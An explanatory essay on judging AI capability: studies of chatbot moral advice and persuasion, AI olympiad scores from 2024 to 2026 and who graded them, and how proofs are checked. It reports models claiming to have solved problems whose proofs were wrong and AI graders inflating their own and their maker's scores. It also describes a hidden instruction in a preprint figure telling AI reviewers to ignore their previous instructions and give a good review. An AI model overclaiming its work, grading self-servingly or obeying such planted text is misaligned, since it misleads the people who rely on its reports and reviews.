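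Participants' agreement with the answers could have affected the result that Aharoni and colleagues obtained, but flattery can't explain it, because participants judged explanations of strangers' misdeeds and there was no asker to flatter. Participants agreed with GPT-4's answers more than with the students', by a net margin of about two passages in ten. That is slightly surprising, because the researchers had picked the students' answers partly for how much two trained raters agreed with them.

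### Persuasion, with and without reasons

Terwiesch sees persuasion as a problem for his own study. He told Scientific American that a sufficiently persuasive adviser could also convince him that its ethical advice was good. On this view, a high rating given straight after reading shows that the reply persuaded the reader, whether by good reasons or by salesmanship. He also worries about abuse by systems that can charm people. Aharoni and colleagues have a similar concern. They suggest that a model may be able to bullshit convincingly about morality, using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of "bullshit" as an attempt to persuade with no regard for truth.

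Models are good at persuasion. Carrasco-Farré (2024), in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, started from the premise that they are as persuasive as people. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, review studies with stronger results. In one, short conversations with ChatGPT reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, and the drop was still there two months later. In another, a model's arguments for vaccination improved people's attitudes more than public material from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did.

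In those two cases the model was presumably arguing for something true, so its persuasiveness helped people. With moral advice, though, readers may be unable to tell a sound argument from one that is only well presented. Landes and colleagues distinguish using your own judgment, where you weigh the adviser's reasons and find them convincing, from deferring, where you accept a conclusion because the adviser said it. If raters mostly defer, their approval is poor evidence of how good the reasoning is.

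*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) suggests that the reasons given for moral advice matter surprisingly little. In May 2023, 1,269 people answered a version of the trolley problem in which the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing him. Before answering, each person read advice for or against pushing the stranger, which ChatGPT had written in December 2022. Half the versions included ChatGPT's argument, and half gave only its recommendation. Half named ChatGPT as the source, and half credited "a moral advisor".

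The table gives the percentage of people who then said that pushing the stranger was right.

| Named source | Advice | With an argument | Without an argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Push him | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT | Don't push him | 27% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Push him | 75% | 78% |
| Moral advisor | Don't push him | 18% | 19% |

The advice shifted opinion by 43 to 59 percentage points. Neither an accompanying argument nor the named source made a detectable difference. Krügel and colleagues think people facing a painful choice welcome any advice that lets them escape it.

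Their participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it came with an argument (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6) than when it didn't (3.29), but they weren't any more likely to follow it. Among people who followed advice that included an argument, those who thought it came from ChatGPT found it more plausible (4.31) than those who thought the same words came from a moral advisor (3.79). Krügel and colleagues interpret this as rationalisation. In their view, people who had followed a machine they didn't regard as a moral authority told themselves afterwards that its advice must have been sensible. If they are right, how people rate advice can depend partly on whether they have already accepted it.

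The result is limited evidence about advice columns, because pushing a stranger off a bridge is very unlike the problems people send to columnists, and participants saw one recommendation rather than two competing ones. Landes and colleagues improved on the first point by using everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In their first study, participants trusted human advisers more than models but found the models equally persuasive. In another, participants talked to a real model that the researchers had set up to give either sensible or irrelevant advice at first. The quality of that early advice made no difference to how persuasive the model's later advice was.

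Their last study gave some participants good reasons for the model's advice, some no reasons, and some patently absurd ones. Good reasons persuaded people no more than an unsupported recommendation, which agrees with Krügel and colleagues' findings. But absurd reasons seemed to make the advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check each answer in turn and accept it if it seems good enough.

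A reader who works like that could reject nonsense but would have trouble ranking two competent answers. This could be why the seven-point ratings of GPT-4 and Appiah in the Wharton study were nearly identical. Both may have passed a test that most coherent, well-written advice would pass. The similar ratings show that GPT-4's advice wasn't obviously absurd, but they are weak evidence that the two advisers were equally wise.

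### How much style would have to matter

Log-odds can show how easily an effect of style could change the conclusion, because they put percentages on a scale where separate influences can be added and subtracted. If people choose GPT-4's advice with probability *p*, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50% preference has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. The 57% preference that Meincke and colleagues found in their pilot has odds of 0.57 / 0.43, or about 1.33, and log-odds of about 0.28.

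Now suppose the log-odds are the sum of two parts, one for the substance of GPT-4's advice and one for its style. Suppose also that readers prefer GPT-4's style to Appiah's, and that this adds 0.5. This figure is hypothetical, since nobody has measured the real one. If two replies had equally good substance, an advantage of 0.5 would mean that people chose the one in GPT-4's style about 62% of the time.

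Subtracting the effect of style leaves 0.28 − 0.5 = −0.22 for the substance, which converts back to a probability of 1 / (1 + *e*^0.22), or about 0.45. So if both replies were in the same style, people would choose GPT-4's advice only about 45% of the time and Appiah's more often.

A smaller style advantage of 0.28 would exactly account for GPT-4's lead. But readers may have preferred Appiah's prose, since he is an accomplished writer and GPT-4 was imitating him from a single example. If that gave him a style advantage of 0.3, the preference for GPT-4's substance alone would be about 64%.

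The Wharton experiment provides one comparison for judging whether an effect of 0.5 is realistic. When Meincke and colleagues labelled the replies, the log-odds of choosing GPT-4's advice were 0.32 lower than when they hid the source. The words were the same in both groups, so the labels alone had a larger effect than GPT-4's whole lead in the pilot. A difference in style, which readers can see on the page, could plausibly have a similar effect.

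The original estimate of the lead was also uncertain. Meincke and colleagues estimated it at 0.29 after allowing for differences between raters and letters, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.58. In their larger experiment, the 53.7% preference for GPT-4's unlabelled advice corresponds to a lead of only about 0.15.

The result that Howe and colleagues reported is harder to attribute to style alone. About 73% of their participants thought GPT-4's length-matched answer was better, which is a log-odds of about 1. Subtracting 0.5 for style would still leave GPT-4 ahead, at about 62%. For style to account for the entire lead, participants would have to prefer GPT-4's answer 73% of the time when the two answers were equal in substance. That is possible, especially as GPT-4 had no columnist's style to copy in that study, but it would require a style effect about twice as large.

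All of this assumes that style and substance add separately to a rating. They may not, since polish might help a weak argument more than a strong one. A direct test would be to rewrite Appiah's advice in GPT-4's style and GPT-4's in Appiah's, then have readers compare all four versions. Meincke and colleagues call for research that separates style from substance, and Aharoni and colleagues suggest presenting moral responses as illustrations, which would avoid prose.

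### Whose opinion of the advice should count

Gary Marcus considers it "wrongheaded" to trust crowd workers over Appiah, because ethical dilemmas usually have no straightforward right answer and a rater who reads quickly might have trouble accepting a reply that Appiah reached after long thought.

He is probably right that raters hurried. Meincke and colleagues dropped any response that came less than 20 seconds after the letter appeared. But Appiah's and GPT-4's replies totaled more than 650 words, which most people need over two minutes to read, so someone could have skimmed for half a minute and still been counted. The rule removed about 3% of the crowd workers' choices and 15% of the MBA students', perhaps because the crowd workers were earning $15 and the students were volunteers.

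However, haste alone doesn't explain why GPT-4 won. A rater who paid no attention would choose at random and pick GPT-4 half the time. Haste could produce a lead only if it favoured GPT-4 in particular, for instance because people who skim rely on how polished a reply looks. That is plausible, but the study by Meincke and colleagues has no direct evidence for it. The academics and clergy took around four minutes over each choice and didn't clearly prefer either adviser.

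Marcus's objection also doesn't show that Appiah's advice was better, only that the ratings aren't evidence either way. To show that it was better, someone would have to argue that Appiah's long consideration makes his answers more likely to be right, which requires an account of moral expertise rather than a better survey.

One possible response to Marcus is that almost everyone who writes to a columnist is a layperson, and advice that they can't follow or won't accept does them little good, however carefully a philosopher thought about it. On this view, the right test is to ask ordinary readers which reply is more useful.

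A layperson can judge perfectly well whether a reply is clear and tactful, whether it addresses the question, and whether it suggests something they could actually do. These are some of the things that make advice good, and GPT-4 seems to have equalled or beaten professionals on them.

A blind preference rating doesn't work for judging what the letter-writer ought to do, because ethical dilemmas usually involve other people. The man with the trust fund is married to a doctor, who has as much at stake in the advice as he does and may have spent ten years working longer hours than necessary. Raters imagined being the man keeping the secret, and nobody asked them to imagine being the doctor. Advice that suited him at the doctor's expense could therefore score very well for usefulness. The restaurant comparison fails here because a diner's choice of dish rarely harms anyone at another table.

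Marcus and the reply are right about different things. Lay ratings are good evidence of how well advice serves the person who receives it, at least at the moment of reading, but poor evidence of whether the advice is morally correct.

### What raters don't get to see

The ratings are an imperfect measure even of how useful a reply is to the asker. Raters saw only the printed letter, but its writer knows much that isn't in it, such as how a spouse has reacted to bad news before. A reply that seems sensible to a rater may therefore seem hopeless to the person who would have to act on it. Raters also couldn't ask follow-up questions, and being able to ask them is one of the main advantages of consulting a chatbot instead of a newspaper.

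Raters saw only one GPT-4 reply to each letter, so they couldn't tell whether its advice was consistent. Inconsistency was a weakness of early models. When researchers asked ChatGPT in December 2022 whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five, it recommended the sacrifice for some wordings of the question and opposed it for others, though each answer might have seemed reasonable alone. According to Krügel and colleagues, ChatGPT later began to recognise the trolley problem and stopped taking a side. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which several language models said "no" more often than "yes" to moral dilemmas, even when rewording had left the situation logically identical. Detecting faults like these requires many answers to related questions, which is one reason to test advice in ways that don't depend on preference.

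Raters also did not find out how the advice turned out. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that they measured immediate preferences, not decisions over time. If a reply persuaded the man to confess and he did it badly, over dinner in front of friends, he might wish that his adviser had said less about honesty and more about timing.

The columnists also had a somewhat different job from GPT-4, because they write for a newspaper's readers as well as for the person with the problem. A good column has to interest people who will never be in that situation. Appiah may devote a paragraph to a general principle the letter-writer doesn't need, and the columnists in the study by Howe and colleagues, who averaged 142 words, may have been limited by print space. Raters who imagined themselves as the letter-writer would give no credit for any of this.

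But the columnists had an advantage too. Newspapers choose which letters to print, and presumably prefer those on which their columnist has something worthwhile to say, so GPT-4 was answering letters that suited Appiah. Nobody has tested how GPT-4 would have done on the letters he passed over.

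## Olympiad results from 2024 to 2026 and who graded them

Countries propose the olympiad problems, and nobody picks them to suit a contestant, whereas newspapers may print letters that suit their columnist. The six problems for 2026 came from Luxembourg, Ukraine, Russia, Switzerland, Latvia and Taiwan, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). Scores also don't depend on whether graders like a solution, since a proof with a false step loses points however well it reads. A model's score can still mislead, depending on who marked the proofs and how much time and help the model had, and those conditions changed a good deal between 2024 and 2026.

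### Silver level in 2024

In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. The four solutions earned full marks, for a total of 28 points, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). A gold medal required 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. One of the problems AlphaProof solved was the hardest in the competition, which only five contestants solved.

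AlphaProof writes formal proofs in Lean, a computer language in which a program can check every step. People have written too few Lean proofs to train a model on, so Google had a version of its Gemini model translate about a million ordinary problems into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or a disproof of each one. Bad translations often produce false statements, and AlphaProof could learn from disproving them. Google used each attempt that Lean accepted to train the language model that suggested the steps, which let AlphaProof solve harder problems. The training algorithm was AlphaZero, which Google had earlier used to master chess, shogi and Go. Google published the full method in the journal Nature in November 2025.

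AlphaProof kept training during the contest by generating variations on each problem and learning from proving them until it found a complete solution. The two systems solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others, far longer than contestants get. People translated the problems into formal language by hand before the systems started.

The mathematicians Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems, marked the solutions under the olympiad's scoring rules. Lean had already checked AlphaProof's proofs, so the score hardly depended on their judgment. The comparison with contestants is much less reliable, because AlphaProof took up to three days and a good contestant given that long would probably score higher than in the exam.

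### Chatbots on the USA olympiad

AlphaProof was a specialist system, and the general-purpose models of early 2025 performed far worse. Many of them did well on the AIME, an American contest that counts only the final numerical answer. In *Proof or Bluff*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs and, like the International Mathematical Olympiad, is scored out of 42. They ran the first models within hours of the problems' release, before solutions could enter any training data.

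Each model attempted every problem four times. The four judges had all represented their countries at the IMO or reached the last stage of team selection. Two judges marked each problem independently. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model released before the contest, averaged 10.3 points. An updated DeepSeek model released after the contest averaged 12.6 points, or 30%. Seven of the eleven models averaged less than 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks.

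Contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models' solutions almost always ended with a claim of success, whether or not the proof was correct. A company's claim that its model has solved an olympiad problem is therefore weak evidence until someone competent has read the proof.

Public models did about as badly on the IMO itself in July 2025. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, gave them the problems and summed up the result as "Not Even Bronze" (Gadgil, 2025, *AI for Mathematics*). The best score was 31%, again from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

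### The two golds of July 2025

The same month, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42. Both models read the official problems and wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, without translation into Lean, within the contestants' time limits. Each solved the first five problems and failed the sixth.

Google's model, a version of Gemini Deep Think, pursued several possible solutions at once and combined them before answering. Google had also given it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general tips on approaching olympiad questions (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). According to OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet access.

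The models' score was exactly enough for gold. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI chatbots claim gold at International Math Olympiad* reports that 67 of 630 contestants also won gold, so at least 67 school pupils matched or beat the models. Zira Daily (2025) gives the number of contestants as 641, from 112 countries.

*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argued that the seven-point rise from 28 was not a leap. Epoch AI judged that the five solved problems were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. Without a problem of intermediate difficulty, the contest gave the models little chance to show a new ability, which is a good reason not to read much into the rise.

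According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written before the 2025 contest, the best general-purpose models could solve two of the six USA olympiad problems. The developer and blogger Simon Willison thought the 2025 result much more impressive than the 2024 silver, because a single model had achieved it within the time limit without anyone translating the problems first.

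### The dispute over "officially graded"

Google's solutions went to IMO coordinators, the officials who mark contestants' work. Coordinators use a marking scheme they settle before the exam (Chen, 2025, *IMO 2024 and 2025*). Luong and Lockhart wrote that the coordinators had "officially graded and certified" the results by the same criteria as students' work. In the same announcement, IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirmed the 35 points and said graders had found the solutions clear and mostly easy to follow.

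OpenAI used its own panel of three former IMO medallists, who each graded every proof independently. According to The Sizzle, an Australian technology newsletter, the company had reportedly declined earlier in the year to take part in the official process.

The companies also disagreed about the timing of their announcements. OpenAI published first, on the Saturday. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, then said his company had waited because the IMO's board had asked laboratories not to publish until independent experts had verified their results and the students had received the recognition they deserved. OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that his company had spoken to a member of the board before announcing, and OpenAI maintained that it had permission to publish that day.

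sragavan99 (2025), a volunteer from the host country, Australia, helped to set and grade the problems and criticized the AI companies in *IMO 2025*. According to the post, one company announced its result within an hour of the students receiving their medals, and staff from another approached graders at the celebration dinner and asked them to mark its model's solutions on the spot. The post names neither company. The volunteer calls any claim of official grading a misrepresentation "at best", because asking a couple of coordinators to judge solutions is very different from grading through a channel that all the responsible officials have endorsed. Another coordinator, in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, also objected that the IMO had no formal agreements or rules for AI entries.

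Dolinar's statement makes Google's score hard to doubt, since the IMO's president is unlikely to confirm 35 points that his graders hadn't awarded. The volunteer's objection is stronger as a complaint about procedure, because the IMO didn't control the test, as Dolinar acknowledged. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, he said the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computing power, any human involvement, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. Google's announcement includes a similar note. Google alone therefore vouched for how its model had produced the five proofs that the IMO confirmed were correct.

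That matters because a company can raise its score without improving its model. It could have the model write a hundred solutions and submit only the best one, which no contestant can do. The mathematician Terence Tao, an IMO gold medallist, cautioned that what an AI system can do depends on how people test it. Prompts can also give away answers. In the discussion under the coordinator's post, one contributor pointed out that just including the number 6 in the prompt for the fourth problem would be cheating.

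The IMO has not endorsed OpenAI's result, but the company posted its proofs online, as Google did. Any mathematician could check them for mistakes, and many people had a motive to do so. Readers therefore didn't have to trust the three medallists, although they still had to trust OpenAI's account of the test conditions.

### Full marks in 2026

Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 were the first models whose makers claimed 42 points under the IMO's official judging. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) describes dots-note-3.0 as a test version and the lightest of a family of three models. Xiaohongshu promised to release the model openly, which would let outsiders run it on later olympiads and partly address Dolinar's point about reproducibility.

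The IMO doesn't appear to have published a confirmation like Dolinar's in 2025. AFP attributed both scores to the companies, quoted nobody from the IMO, and cited the IMO's scoreboard only for the contestants. The Romanian newspaper Jurnalul (2026) states that the organisers graded both models. The companies are probably telling the truth, since the organisers could easily contradict a false claim about their own marking.

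Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the same problems to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the startup Axiom Math. He reported that each scored 42 points, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*. Jurnalul reports, citing unnamed analysts, that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the grading.

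Petrov and colleagues had tried this kind of grading in 2025, with poor results. They asked three models to grade the USA olympiad attempts, giving them the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a marked answer. Claude 3.7 gave its own solutions an average of 18.4 points, compared with 1.5 from the human judges. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own 19.5, compared with 0.9 from the judges. The third model, o4-mini, came much closer to the judges but gave 41% more points to solutions from OpenAI, its own maker.

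Graders built on 2026 models are probably much better than these. But nobody has reported how Das's agents treated a wrong proof, and four perfect scores out of four don't show that the agents could recognise one. The scores are still plausible, given what Huawei and Xiaohongshu reported. Proofs in Lean would be better evidence than Das's marks, because anyone could run the checker without relying on a grader.

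The table lists the results in order of how good the evidence is that the solutions were correct, with the best first.

| Result | Score | Time | Kind of proof | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | 28 | Up to three days for a problem | Formal | Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, after a computer check |
| Google, 2025 | 35 | Contest time limit | Prose, published | IMO coordinators, with the president's confirmation |
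| OpenAI, 2025 | 35 | Contest time limit | Prose, published | Three former medallists on OpenAI's own panel |
| Huawei and Xiaohongshu, 2026 | 42 each | A set limit, length not reported | Full written proof | IMO organisers, according to Xiaohongshu |
| Das's four models, 2026 | 42 each | Not reported | Not reported | AI agents, according to Jurnalul |

OpenAI and the two Chinese companies could arguably swap places, depending on whether one prefers public proofs or official graders. Ranking the results by how closely the conditions matched the contestants' would change the order much more. Google's 2024 result would drop a long way, because people translated the problems for its systems, which ran for days.

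In 2026 OpenAI was a "Diamond" sponsor of the IMO Association and gave every gold medallist a year of its most expensive individual ChatGPT plan, according to the IMO's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners*. There is no sign that this has affected any grading, and the IMO's graders did not mark OpenAI's 2025 result. If the IMO grades OpenAI's models in future, it would be fair to ask whether the sponsorship influences the marks.

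### The people the models matched

Seven contestants got full marks in 2026, including three from China's winning team, two from the United States and one from Britain. Only eleven contestants scored more than 38.

The problems varied greatly in difficulty. All six British contestants got full marks on problems 1 and 4, but on each of problems 3 and 6, five of the six got at most one point. The team tied for eighth out of 117 countries, so a model that solved all six problems did far better than most very good contestants could.

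Scores from different years are hard to compare, as the Australian volunteer also warned. In 2025, 67 contestants scored at least 35, the score for solving five problems. In 2026 a score of 32 placed a member of the Chinese team 28th, so at most 27 people reached 35. The change of problems may have affected the models' rise from 35 to 42, but it probably didn't help them, since fewer high scores suggest a harder paper.

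Some of these school pupils train for thousands of hours, and many Fields Medal winners competed at the IMO when they were young. But their expertise is in using school mathematics to solve, within a few hours, problems that somebody has already solved. Research mathematicians choose problems that they may not be able to solve, and Scientific American contrasts the nine hours of the olympiad with research problems that can take nine years.

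Professional mathematicians would not necessarily do better on the olympiad paper. The mathematician Gadgil thought that even the model that scored 31% in 2025 was clearly smarter than him and perhaps smarter than most working mathematicians. Olympiad problems test a particular skill that many professionals have lost or never had. A perfect score shows that a model matches the best pupils at this skill, but it is rather indirect evidence of its ability in mathematics generally.

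Because scores are capped at 42 points, even a perfect score gives limited information about this one skill. Suppose one model solves any given olympiad problem 90% of the time and another does so 99% of the time. If the problems are independent, the weaker model solves all six with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%, and the stronger one with probability 0.99⁶, or about 94%. Although the weaker model fails ten times as often on each problem, the stronger one is less than twice as likely to get full marks, so a single perfect paper is very weak evidence for telling them apart.

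Celia and dots-note-3.0 tied with the seven contestants, but a company could look for a lead in something the score doesn't measure, such as speed. In 2024, AlphaGeometry 2 found its proof within 19 seconds of receiving the translated problem, which is less time than any contestant would need to write the proof down.

### Tests harder than the olympiad

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's mostly private collection of difficult problems, and Tier 4, its hardest level, contains research-level problems. When Tier 4 opened in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last problem that no model had solved, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, so this test too has reached its score ceiling.

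FrontierMath grades final answers, and Petrov and colleagues point out that this can't assess the reasoning. A model can reach a correct number by an argument that would earn very little at the olympiad. So although the Tier 4 problems involve much harder mathematics, their grading checks each solution less strictly than the IMO's does.

Unlike olympiads, open problems have no maximum score. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of them, asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be the same distance apart. Four points allow at most five such pairs, which occur when the points form two equilateral triangles sharing a side. The question is very hard for large numbers of points. Erdős suggested an answer and offered $300, later $500, to anyone who could prove or disprove it. The Washington Post (2026) reported in June that an AI system had settled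 the problem eight decades after he posed it, and that Noga Alon of Princeton had called the result a "spectacular solution".

Solving an open problem is the best kind of evidence that a system has beaten human experts, because it compares the system with every mathematician who had tried the problem and failed. However, the evidence is selective, since successes make the news but nobody publishes a full count of the open problems on which the same systems made no progress. Some problems have also stayed open mainly because few people worked on them.

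The First Proof project avoids this by fixing the problems in advance. Its second round gave four AI systems ten research-level problems that they could not have seen in training, and anonymous specialists in each field marked the answers. The project published the results on 10 June 2026, and Nature reported that the systems fell short of top mathematicians. The results cover systems from that spring, though, and GPT-6 Astra appeared three months later.

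## How a proof is checked, and where the checking can fail

FrontierMath's answer key, First Proof's specialists and the Lean program that checked AlphaProof's work are not equally strict, so how much to trust a mathematical result depends on how it was checked.

### One olympiad problem, worked through

In Problem 1 of the 2026 olympiad (IMO, 2026), a blackboard holds 2026 whole numbers greater than 1, some of which may be equal. In each move, Confucius picks two numbers greater than 1, *m* and *n*, from different places on the board. He replaces one with their greatest common divisor, gcd(*m*, *n*), the largest whole number that divides both. He replaces the other with lcm(*m*, *n*) / gcd(*m*, *n*), where lcm(*m*, *n*) is their least common multiple, the smallest whole number that both divide. He continues for as long as he can.

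Contestants have to prove that he always finishes with exactly one number greater than 1, and that this number, *M*, doesn't depend on his choices.

Suppose the board held only 12 and 18. Their greatest common divisor is 6 and their least common multiple is 36, so the new numbers are 6 and 36 / 6 = 6. In the next move, 6 and 6 become 6 and 1. Only one number is now greater than 1, so Confucius has to stop, and *M* = 6.

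The proof that he always has to stop uses a score for the board. The score is the total number of prime factors of all the numbers, including repeats, plus the count of numbers greater than 1. Since 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 and 18 = 2 × 3 × 3, the board starts with 6 prime factors and 2 numbers greater than 1, a score of 8. After the first move the score is 4 + 2 = 6, and after the second it is 2 + 1 = 3.

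Every move lowers the score. The two new numbers multiply to lcm(*m*, *n*), which equals *m* × *n* divided by gcd(*m*, *n*). If the greatest common divisor is more than 1, the board therefore loses at least one prime factor, and the count of numbers greater than 1 can't rise. If the greatest common divisor is 1, the new numbers are 1 and *m* × *n*, so the board keeps all its prime factors but has one fewer number greater than 1. The score is a whole number that can't go below zero, so it can fall only finitely many times and the moves must end. At least one number greater than 1 always remains, because the two new numbers multiply to more than 1.

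For the other half of the problem, we follow a single prime, such as 2. If 2 divides *m* exactly *a* times and *n* exactly *b* times, then it divides gcd(*m*, *n*) exactly min(*a*, *b*) times, the smaller of the two, and lcm(*m*, *n*) exactly max(*a*, *b*) times, the larger. So a move replaces the exponents *a* and *b* with min(*a*, *b*) and |*a* − *b*|.

Any whole number that divides both *a* and *b* also divides their difference. Conversely, the larger exponent is the sum of the two new ones, so any number that divides both new exponents divides both old ones. The greatest common divisor of all the exponents of 2 on the board therefore never changes. At the end every number except *M* is 1 and has exponent 0, so this divisor is the exponent of 2 in *M*. The same is true for every other prime, so the starting numbers determine *M*. For 12 and 18, the exponents of 2 are 2 and 1, those of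 3 are 1 and 2, and both pairs have a greatest common divisor of 1, so *M* = 2 × 3 = 6.

Evan Chen's *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026) also contains the argument about exponents. Chen gives a slightly different proof that the moves run out, noting that each move either puts another 1 on the board or lowers the product of all the numbers.

A reader can check each of these steps with a pencil, without trusting the author or liking the prose. Mistakes are just as easy to expose. Suppose a contestant claims that the product of the numbers falls at *every* move. It did with 12 and 18, but 4 and 9 become 1 and 36, and the product stays 36, so the claim is false.

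The three usual ways of checking mathematics differ in how much of the argument they examine. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Way of checking | What it examines | What a reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a final answer | The last line | The answer key, and the reasoning behind the answer |
| Human marking of a written proof | The whole argument, except steps the marker takes to be routine | The marker's skill, care and impartiality |
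| A formal proof in Lean | Every step | The translation of the problem into Lean, any added assumptions, and Lean's checking program |

### Matching a final answer

A computer can mark thousands of final answers in a moment, with no disagreement between markers, which is why many tests of AI models, including the AIME and FrontierMath, work this way. But a correct answer can come from a false rule, as Problem 1 shows. Suppose a test asked which number remains after Confucius starts with 12 and 18. Someone who believed that *M* is always the greatest common divisor of the starting numbers would answer 6 and get full credit, even though that rule is false.

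Starting with 4 and 8 exposes the mistake. Their greatest common divisor is 4, but the board goes to 4 and 2, then 2 and 2, and finally 2 and 1. Good test-writers look for questions like this one, where the tempting shortcut fails, though they can't anticipate every shortcut.

The answer key can also be wrong. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems. People had been quoting the old version for well over a year. Such errors usually make a good model look worse, because its correct answers are marked wrong. Scores on the old version were therefore unreliable, and probably too low for the best models.

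GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the corrected Tier 4 problems is some evidence that the new answer key is correct, because a model would rarely match a wrong number in the key by chance. This reasoning fails if the model had seen the key.

### Marking by people

A human marker reads the argument itself and would catch the contestant's mistaken belief that the product always falls. Olympiad markers also have the advantage of starting with a correct solution and a shared mark scheme.

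The marking scheme matters much more for incomplete solutions than for complete ones. If a contestant finds the exponents that never change but assumes that the moves run out, one sensible mathematician might award four points and another six, and only an agreed scheme can settle it. A complete and correct proof deserves seven under any scheme. Scores of 35 and 42 consist entirely of full marks and zeros, so they depend less on the scheme than most contestants' scores do. This makes it less worrying that OpenAI appointed its own panel in 2025.

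Every written proof leaves out steps that its author considers routine, and the marker has to notice these gaps and decide whether the missing steps are routine. A tired marker might well accept a claim such as "the product clearly falls" without checking it.

Marking a proof is much harder when nobody has a solution to compare it with. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on all ten problems in the first round of First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether such answers are correct without expert review. Scientific American reported that experts quickly questioned some solutions that had looked credible at first, and that proper vetting would take days.

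Companies would like AI models to take over proof checking, but the AI graders that Petrov and colleagues tried in 2025 did badly. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University in Australia, describes a more recent case in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). She asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about the papers that a newer OpenAI model had written, and its response described at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination".

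That verdict is hard to use because GPT-5.6 Sol may have been right, or it may have failed to follow an argument that was too hard for it. A verdict that doesn't identify an error is only as reliable as the grader. If the grader points to a particular false line, anyone with the right training can check it, so it doesn't matter whether the grader was a professor or a chatbot.

Unlike human markers, AI graders can also be manipulated by instructions hidden in the work they grade. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, the research-fraud investigator Nick Brown found one in a figure of a preprint, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. The instruction was for any AI model reading the paper to ignore its previous instructions and write a good review. The paper, since retracted by its publisher, was about biomechanics, but someone could hide the same instruction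 in a mathematical solution.

### Formal proofs in Lean

Lean removes the need for a marker to decide which steps are routine. Here is a Lean version of the fact that two odd numbers always have an even sum:

```
theorem odd_add_odd (a b : ℕ) :
    ∃ c, (2*a + 1) + (2*b + 1) = 2*c :=
  ⟨a + b + 1, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines are the statement that, for all natural numbers *a* and *b*, there is a number *c* such that the sum of the two odd numbers equals 2*c*. The last line is the proof, which gives *a* + *b* + 1 as the value of *c* and calls a tool named omega to do the arithmetic.

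Tools like omega, or a language model, can search for a proof by any method. Lean then passes the finished proof to its kernel, a small program that checks each step against fixed rules of logic. The kernel rejects an invalid proof, whether the error came from a bug in omega or a mistake by the language model. Users still have to trust the kernel, but it is short enough for specialists to inspect, and programmers have written separate checkers to compare it with. Lean also lets users add their own assumptions or leave a gap with a placeholder, so careful readers have Lean list what a proof relies on and check that list.

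A person who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can skip the proof if Lean has checked it. A mathematician writing in Scientific American pointed out that a human would only need to understand the technical terms in the theorem's statement. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, sets out ten results in 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A Lean proof accompanies each result, so such a reader can concentrate on the statements.

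The statements need careful reading, though. If someone mistakenly ended the second line of the example with *c* instead of 2*c*, the theorem would be only that the sum of two odd numbers equals some number. Lean would accept a trivial proof of it, and the theorem would have nothing to do with even numbers.

Problem 1 can be mistranslated in a subtler way. "For every sequence of moves, there is a number that Confucius ends with" resembles "There is a number that Confucius ends with, for every sequence of moves." But only the second sentence requires the number to be the same each time, which is half of what contestants had to prove. A translator could also make the problem impossible by writing that Confucius must pick two different *numbers*, when the problem says different *places*. He would then get stuck at 6 and 6, and the claim that one number remains would be false. The impossible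 version wastes a prover's time, but the weakened version is more dangerous because it ends in an accepted proof of the wrong statement.

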